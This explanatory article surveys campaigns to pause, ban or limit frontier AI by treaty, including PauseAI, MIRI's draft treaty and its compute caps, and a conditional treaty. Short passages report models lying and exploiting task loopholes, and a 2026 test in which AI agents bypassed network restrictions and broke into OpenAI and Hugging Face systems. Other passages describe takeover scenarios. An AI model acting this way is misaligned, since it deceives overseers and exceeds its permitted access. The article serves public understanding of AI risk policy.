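# Calls to pause, halt or limit AI by treaty: what campaigners want and how they are judged

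## What are campaigners asking for?

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaign groups and employees of AI companies have published appeals to slow, pause or prohibit development of the most capable AI systems. Most of the organisers believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they agree much less about the remedy. One camp wants companies to stop training stronger systems now. Another wants a prohibition on superintelligence. A third wants a treaty that requires audits of the largest models from the start and obliges states to pause the models' development if public testing bodies find the risk unacceptable. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow progress without stopping it.

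### The ideas behind the appeals

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe but not an existential risk, because the survivors could rebuild. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion. It does not exist yet, but several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) say they aim to build it.

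Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to how developers make these systems. They use an automated training process to adjust hundreds of billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a choice or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody can set its goals by hand. Meanwhile, models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If companies use the same methods to build superintelligence, they may create a system that pursues goals they did not intend and that humans cannot stop. It might kill people deliberately, for instance to prevent them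 from building a rival AI, or incidentally, while pursuing an aim that takes no account of human survival.

The possible speed of AI progress adds to the worry. Scher and colleagues think recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn, could push capabilities far past the human level within months or a few years. Developers would then have little time to notice an alignment failure, and perhaps no chance to correct it.

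The failures that Scher and colleagues list are real but small: users can trick models into breaking their rules, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and sometimes lie. These cases show that current training does not produce dependable obedience, but the claim that a superintelligence would seek control or get it rests on extrapolation. Experts are also divided. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The case for a halt does not depend on majority agreement or a high probability, though. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is already far beyond the risk governments tolerate from nuclear power.

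Most proposals would regulate AI through compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some threshold of training compute, with suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold for models that carry systemic risk. Compute appeals to regulators because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

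A fixed compute limit, however, would let through more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years.

### The six-month pause letter

The first appeal came days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that bound all the key companies, and for a government moratorium if they did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent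 audit, while governments would set up regulators, track large pools of compute and make developers liable for harm. All other AI research could continue.

Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drafted the open letter in consultation with the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The remaining signatories did not help write it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested total training compute in the FAQs as a workable stand-in. It also conceded that the reforms listed in the letter would take longer than six months.

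The first signatories included Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Bengio (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*). The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, although higher figures circulated in 2023. Some early names were false because the text leaked before publication and pranksters added people who had never signed.

Critics objected to the letter within a day. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called a moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that it would hold back useful applications and that only governments could enforce it, which would set a bad precedent for technologies they did not understand. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said the letter added to the industry's hype and distracted from harms AI was already causing.

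No laboratory paused, and six months after the letter, work on advanced AI was still moving ahead quickly, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). But the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules, and the British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who had organised the letter, now hoped the summit would help slow AI.

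It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus, who had signed the letter, gave it some of the credit for governments' attention to AI, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have drawn politicians' attention anyway. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done damage, telling Axios that its organisers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

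### What the signatories expected

Few of the people who had asked for a pause were surprised when none happened. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, at a time when people kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites.

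For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received answers from 37 and interviewed 21, including academics, lawyers and company heads on five continents. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line".

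They signed the letter to be heard. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could leave on its own, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner believed the letter had done so. Others were addressing regulators or the public. All of them thought AI was developing too fast, but most did not fear an apocalypse and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms. They also disagreed about what should be done. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, whereas the programmer James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

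The sample is small and lopsided. About three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and Struckman and Kupiec deliberately wrote to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection. People with doubts may also have been more willing to explain themselves. But the finding fits Tegmark's own account and a later episode that the blogger Scott Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, in which the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for the plain six-month version. He called the letter a compromise that people had signed to support one or another of the positions it fell between. A long list of names on an open letter, or on one of the later petitions, is therefore good evidence that people are concerned but poor evidence that they support the exact measure in the text.

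### One sentence on extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that also warned about AI but did not call for a pause. The statement ranks reducing extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show experts who took them seriously how many others did too.

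Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk when it was released on 30 May. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

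Company heads could sign because the sentence did not commit them to any law, limit or date. They could keep building more powerful models in the belief that careful developers should lead. The signatories' agreement on the danger hid a disagreement over what to do, and they have since supported different proposals. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Amodei signed a July 2026 statement in which company employees asked only for tools to control the pace of development.

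### Five points of comparison

The later proposals range from a single sentence to a full draft treaty. Readers can compare them by asking five questions, each illustrated here with the 2023 pause letter.

1. What does the proposal restrict? The letter covered the training of models beyond GPT-4 and left the use of existing models alone. Other texts extend to research, or to the speed of progress.
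2. What is the trigger, the event or finding that brings the restriction into force? The letter had none, since its signatories wanted the pause at once.
3. Who must act first? The letter turned to the companies, with governments as the fallback. The answer matters because whoever stops alone may simply hand the lead to a rival.
4. How would anyone enforce it? The letter called for a verifiable pause without describing any means of verification, that is, of checking that the parties keep to the agreement.
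5. What is the exit condition, the thing that must be true before the restriction lifts? The letter set a minimum of six months and attached no test of safety to the end of it.

Four camps have formed since. The protest movement PauseAI (2024) leads the call for an immediate pause. Two groups lead the campaign for a ban. The Future of Life Institute campaigns with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, campaigns with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, promotes the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues set out. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask for pacing.

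| | Pause now | Ban on superintelligence | Conditional treaty | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | PauseAI | Future of Life Institute; Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| What it restricts | Training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence; in the MIRI draft, all training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence | Further development of models above a compute threshold, if they fail audits | Nothing yet; the aim is an ability to slow automated AI research |
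| Trigger | None: starts at once | None: starts once adopted | Audits apply from the start; the pause begins when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, find an unacceptable risk | Not specified |
| Who acts first | Any country can begin, the US above all; then a treaty among all UN members | In the MIRI draft, the US and China together | States that sign in advance, including the US and China | The US government, in support of an international effort |
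| Enforcement | An international agency approves large training runs; chip tracking and inspections | In the MIRI draft, monitored chips, inspections and sanctions, with disruption of illicit projects if needed | Member states, through audits, reports from cloud providers and inspections | Tools that do not exist yet |
| Exit condition | Developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | By implication, the institutes no longer find the risk unacceptable | Not specified |

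The first two camps are closer than their names suggest. PauseAI would never lift its pause if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. MIRI's cap is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that PauseAI uses as one of its markers for systems beyond GPT-4, so a treaty aimed at superintelligence would also stop the training of much weaker models. The camps disagree more about when limits should start. Supporters of a conditional treaty would let development continue until an institute finds the risk unacceptable, which works only if tests can detect the danger before a model can do serious harm. MIRI's researchers doubt that tests can do this, and want the limit in place before anyone trains such a model.

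## Why do some groups want a pause now?

Like MIRI, PauseAI doubts that tests will catch the danger in time, and it wants governments to stop the training of stronger general-purpose models without waiting for a test result. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found the group in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group has always asked for a pause that lasts until developers can build such systems safely, rather than for six months.

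### What PauseAI would stop

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal more than once. In October 2024 it still wanted to pause models more powerful than GPT-4, which it defined as those that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, had over 10¹² parameters (the weights that training sets), or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. By February 2025 it was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", but its criteria had changed little. It kept the size and compute limits and replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 had itself scored about 86%. Companies have since trained models that score well above that, so a pause on the February 2025 terms would now stop the training of fairly ordinary models as well as the best ones.

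Under PauseAI's proposal, developers could train a model above the pause threshold only if they could guarantee its safety. They would still need permission for most of what they do below it. A new agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve training runs for models with about a billion parameters or more. A model with a billion parameters is small enough to run on a phone. The agency would also approve each release, after outside testers had found no dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt from the pause.

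PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, where no inspector would find it. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and even progress in chips, for instance in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto them. It would also ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes committed with their systems, partly because both measures would slow companies down.

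PauseAI has lost faith in ordinary diplomacy. In 2024 it hoped that the AI safety summits, which Britain had begun the year before, would lead to a treaty. After three summits without a binding result, it called for a faster process that included both the United States and China and gave no single country a veto. The April 2026 version of its proposal adds that a large enough coalition of countries could object to the instructions or values a superhuman system had been given, and could block its release even if PauseAI would otherwise accept it as safe. This would make the pause harder to end than if proof of safety were enough, because a company would have to solve alignment and then persuade much of the world that it had aligned the system to the right things.

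### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US both argue for a pause now, but they have fallen out. PauseAI has an international organisation and several national ones, while PauseAI US is a separate legal entity (Elmore, *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*). Holly Elmore, its director, founded PauseAI US after the 2023 letter. Like PauseAI, it wants a treaty to pause frontier AI development until it can proceed safely and with "representative oversight" (Future of Life Institute, *Holly Elmore*). The institute has funded both groups.

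The groups differ in emphasis. PauseAI is trying to build a body of voters that politicians can see and count. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They also report that PauseAI has worked in more than 15 countries on under $600,000 since 2023, and they call the pause a tool they would drop if a better one appeared. PauseAI US expects to have most of its effect by widening the range of policies that politicians will consider, so that milder safety measures become possible even without a treaty.

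Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organisation no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. PauseAI US was already facing press questions after the April attack on Sam Altman's home, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The email, reproduced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, condemns attacks on people's character but not criticism of their actions. Elmore publicly judges the character of people who work for AI companies or defend them. The two groups disagree about conduct, but their policies remain close.

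### From company promises to a treaty

Stop the AI Race began with the much smaller demand that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly did the same. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025.

On 21 March 2026 his supporters marched through San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people, and Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) repeated that figure, but Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at dozens. The marchers left out Google DeepMind because Hassabis had already agreed informally to something similar. Anthropic had shown interest but made no explicit commitment. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) called the request reasonable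 but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

A promise to stop only if others do is easy to make, because nobody has to act until everybody else does. For the same reason, a single refusal releases all the others from their promises. Somebody would also have to judge whether a rival had "credibly" stopped.

By the next march, on 11 July, Trazzi's group was also calling for an international agreement that included China. Existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Hindustan Times put the San Francisco turnout at over 200, and Financial Express put it at about 400. On 17 September dozens of people walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then City Hall, where they urged the mayor to declare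 a local AI state of emergency. Trazzi said the US government had rebuffed company leaders' requests to regulate AI (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026)).

On 14 November, protesters called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Metro Libre's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people turned out in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris, with rallies planned in some twenty cities, including Montreal and Berlin. In eight months, Stop the AI Race had moved from calling for a mutual pause between companies to calling for something close to the second camp's ban.

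The largest marches took place in London. In February 2026 PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. About 300 people attended at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer (Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*). Pause AI UK held its own march on 21 November. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts attendance at roughly 1,000, while Yeni Şafak reported only hundreds.

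The London crowds are growing, while those in San Francisco show no clear trend. The protests are small for either city. Some people came for reasons other than fear of extinction. Marchers in San Francisco in July also complained about rents, job cuts and environmental damage, and Pull the Plug recruits people with any worry about AI.

### Acting before certainty

Today's models have not killed anyone by escaping human control, but some groups want a pause now largely because they think AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research. Scher and colleagues expect AI to pass the threshold for runaway capabilities before anyone has adequately solved alignment, and think alignment research could take decades to catch up. If they are right, every further advance in capability widens the gap, and researchers need time more than they need stronger models to study.

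They could be wrong about the gap, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his guesses ranged from trivial to impossible. He added that a world where the problem is easy might look much the same for now as one where it is impossible. People who want a pause see this as a reason to stop, because smooth progress so far would then be weak evidence of safety.

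The same difficulty applies to timing. Scher and colleagues do not know where the point of no return lies, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that the danger may not become clearer before it is too late. A model might gain a dangerous ability suddenly during training. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* also accepts that possibility, but concludes only that the rules must exist beforehand, not that training must stop today.

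Some dangers do show warning signs. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later called the incident a warning, but development continued. The incident is evidence against the claim that the first sign of trouble will also be the last, though it also strengthens the case for deciding in advance what a warning should trigger.

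Treaties are also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, which cut their nuclear arsenals. If superintelligence is only a few years away, governments that wait for proof will start talks too late. This is a reason to start negotiating now, but a treaty that takes years to write cannot deliver a pause this year. Supporters of a conditional treaty can make the same argument.

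PauseAI's strategy puts less emphasis on pausing now than its slogan does. Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan that is ready to use, and a movement able to exploit a sudden opportunity. They think that opportunity will almost certainly follow an event that shocks governments into acting. In practice, they are preparing for a pause after such a shock and hoping that people survive it. They differ from the conditional camp mostly because of the risk that no survivable shock will come first. Anyone who thinks that risk is large has a strong reason to want limits before the evidence is in.

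### Stored-up computing power

Critics of a pause worry that AI would advance in one large jump when the pause ended. If governments forbid large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, companies could train a far stronger model as soon as the ban lifts. Society would then have less chance to notice and correct problems than if progress had come in smaller steps. The potential that builds up during the ban is usually called a compute overhang.

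The estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year means that the same chips could do three times as much each year. If the stock of chips also doubled every year (a figure invented for illustration), developers would have six times as much effective computing power after a one-year pause as they had at the start, and 216 times as much after a three-year pause.

PauseAI accepts that a badly designed pause can backfire. Its proposed limits on publishing algorithms are meant to reduce the risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, and limits on chips would slow the build-up of computing power. An agency that approves training runs one by one could also raise the limit in stages, so that the pause ends gradually. Some people sympathetic to a pause would go further and let one international laboratory keep working at the frontier, so that there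 would be no restart.

These answers work, but they make the policy much bigger. A pause on training alone is fairly simple to describe, but it leaves the overhang in place. To shrink the overhang, governments would have to restrict chip-making and parts of computer science, which would be expensive and intrusive. The objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date, like the one in the 2023 letter, because the overhang would build up while very little safety research got done. It is weaker against a pause that ends only when alignment is solved, since a jump in the power of systems that people can control is less frightening.

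### Less careful developers

A pause observed only by cautious developers may let reckless ones win. Zack Davis, a former software engineer at the November protest in San Francisco, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Critics of a pause would accept this as a reason not to pause, but Davis concluded that only a treaty will do (Enikos).

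PauseAI largely agrees with him. Da Rui and Fournes write that pausing unilaterally is not a long-term solution, and the proposal's goal has always been a global treaty. But it also includes a call for individual countries to begin at once. The two positions are compatible only if a country that pauses first can hold out until others join, which is itself disputed. Still, the objection does not apply to a pause that binds every serious competitor.

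It would be hard to get every serious competitor to join a pause. The treaty draft cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent and acknowledges that treaty's record in its annotations. The 1968 treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built weapons anyway, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. The world has so far survived those failures, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to end humanity, an AI treaty with the same record would fail. An incomplete pause could still be worth having, because delaying the leaders also delays anyone who copies them or buys their chips. It would give alignment researchers more time, and its value would depend on how they used it.

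### Lives lost to delay

The last objection is that AI should be built quickly even though it is dangerous. Around 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure many of the diseases that kill them, perhaps including ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The comparison is more persuasive coming from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity. He now suggests that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", a line that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark highlighted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026).

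Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist, and asks which launch date for superintelligence would be best for them. In an invented example, someone who can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, and 400 if it goes well, does better on average by accepting any risk of death below 90%. On those numbers, building it is worthwhile even at a high risk, but the best date depends on how fast the risk falls. Somewhat under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, another year of safety research would be worth the wait only if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

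Bostrom's models refine this basic trade by allowing for progress in safety, discounting benefits far in the future, and allowing for life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer. They also give each extra year of healthy life less weight than the one before, which makes a person less willing to gamble the years they have. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best timeline further.

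Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human ability) and then pause briefly before full deployment. A pause at that stage makes sense if researchers learn most about safety from the nearly finished system. He also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

An obvious objection is that the calculation omits most of what extinction would destroy, because it gives no weight to people not yet born. Many people consider an existential risk worse than any other disaster because it threatens all future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he set this issue aside, and that anyone who wants to know the best timeline all things considered would have to include it. His result therefore depends on a moral view that many of his readers reject.

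People who care only about the living can resist the case for speeding up too. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65, and calls that case abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have the operation, but AI companies, da Rui and Fournes complain, are racing ahead without any democratic agreement to the risk.

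PauseAI can add that its pause would exempt narrow medical AI, so some cures would keep coming. How many is uncertain, and narrow tools probably wouldn't deliver everything Bostrom hopes for from a superintelligence. If alignment turned out to be easy, a long pause could lead to a great many avoidable deaths. But under Bostrom's alternative, developers would move quickly until they were close to superintelligence and then stop at the right moment, and Scher and colleagues' central worry is that nobody knows when that is.

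## What would a ban on superintelligence involve?

MIRI wants the world to stop well short of superintelligence because nobody knows how close is too close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Two months after the book came out, MIRI's researchers published a draft of the treaty they think would prevent this.

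### Why MIRI thinks nobody should build it

The argument rests on five premises, and a reader who rejects any of them has a way out of the conclusion.

1. Companies can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Today's methods would give it goals that its developers did not choose and could not correct.
3. A superintelligence with such goals could overpower humanity, and everyone would die as a result.
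4. Developers will be able to build a superintelligence before they know how to align one.
5. One such system anywhere endangers everyone, so no country can protect itself merely by not building one.

MIRI concludes from these steps that nobody anywhere should build superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. Reviewers have disagreed about how well the book defends each step.

Current models lie and exploit loopholes even though companies have tried to stop both, as Scher and colleagues note. This is some evidence that developers cannot control what their systems aim at, and controlling something smarter than its makers should be much harder. An optimist can answer that young technologies have such faults and that engineers usually fix them eventually. MIRI replies that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so powerful that nobody could recover from a mistake, in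 which case fixing weaker models would be poor practice for fixing those systems. This may be the most important disagreement in the debate, and it is hard to settle because the decisive test would be to build such a system.

Some companies hope to solve alignment in time by having AI do the research. This was the goal of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team and is still a focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues argue that an early system may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while a stronger one is more likely to be dangerous itself. Researchers would also need either to trust the system or to get honest work out of one they did not trust. The plan might still work, but Scher and colleagues conclude that it would be an irresponsible gamble.

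They are also sceptical of relying on better defences. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are far cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first.

The case for the draft treaty rests on a weaker claim than the book's. The book predicts extinction, whereas Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of it justifies a halt. Someone who finds the book's title absurd could therefore still support the treaty if they think the risk outweighs the benefits the world would give up. A halt would also delay mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so Scher and colleagues hope for support from people who do not fear misalignment at all.

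### What countries would promise

Article I of the draft commits each country not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody can say which step would produce it. Countries must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop such work elsewhere.

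An international protocol on blinding laser weapons is one precedent for banning a technology in advance. But it covers only lasers designed to blind people, and somebody could build a superintelligence without meaning to. Scher and colleagues therefore wanted broader wording for a ban on superintelligence.

Article II of the draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI training without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the treaty would ban training runs above certain sizes and certain kinds of research, whatever the developer intended.

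Under Article III, an Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, whose factories make most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

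The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shares power more widely, among a council of fifteen that settles most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. The two-member council could keep secrets and act fast more easily, but a single quarrel between Washington and Beijing could paralyse it. Other countries would also have little say. Under Article XIV, the council's members can amend the treaty by agreeing among themselves, and the amendment binds everyone.

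### How much training the draft allows

Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer must hand over the training code, give the technical body supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing at the site, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone can train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. The technical body can also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

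People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, some of which anyone can download. No government could recall those, so the draft bans post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore cap training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Better algorithms have probably erased that margin. If they cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. The technical body could lower the cap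 to compensate, but only once a treaty exists.

### Which chips would governments register?

Article V requires countries to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, put them in facilities open to inspection and list them in a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

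Scher and colleagues chose sixteen so that an unregistered cluster would take impractically long to reach the training cap. They assume that the chips work in FP8, a number format that trades precision for speed, and that they achieve 50% of their top speed in practice. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8. Sixteen of them therefore manage

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

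At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. The table compares this with a data centre of 100,000 H100s under the same assumptions.

| Limit | Rule above the limit | 16 H100s reach it in | 100,000 H100s reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs permission | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

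A big data centre could exceed the cap in an afternoon, so the draft treaty calls for continuous monitoring there. A small unregistered cluster could not realistically exceed it, but its owner could break the treaty's other limits by secretly retraining a powerful downloaded model, which would take about ten weeks.

Better algorithms are a further problem. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after two years the same sixteen chips could train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, and do it in 81 days. Scher and colleagues accept that the registration limit might have to fall to eight chips, but clusters of fewer than a hundred are already hard to detect.

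### Limits on research

Article VIII restricts research so that better algorithms do not undermine the cap. The restrictions cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which could continue under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

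Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as around two years of ordinary progress would. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help.

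This may be the hardest part of the treaty to apply. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, so officials would have to judge many projects that are both useful and risky. In the United States they would also face a constitutional question. A 1946 law makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. The government nearly tested the law in 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case.

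A ban may be easier to enforce because few people do the critical work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with such researchers and penalises those who break the rules. The draft relies on inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers to catch cheats, but people disagree about whether they could.

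### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore also has to restrain countries that never sign it.

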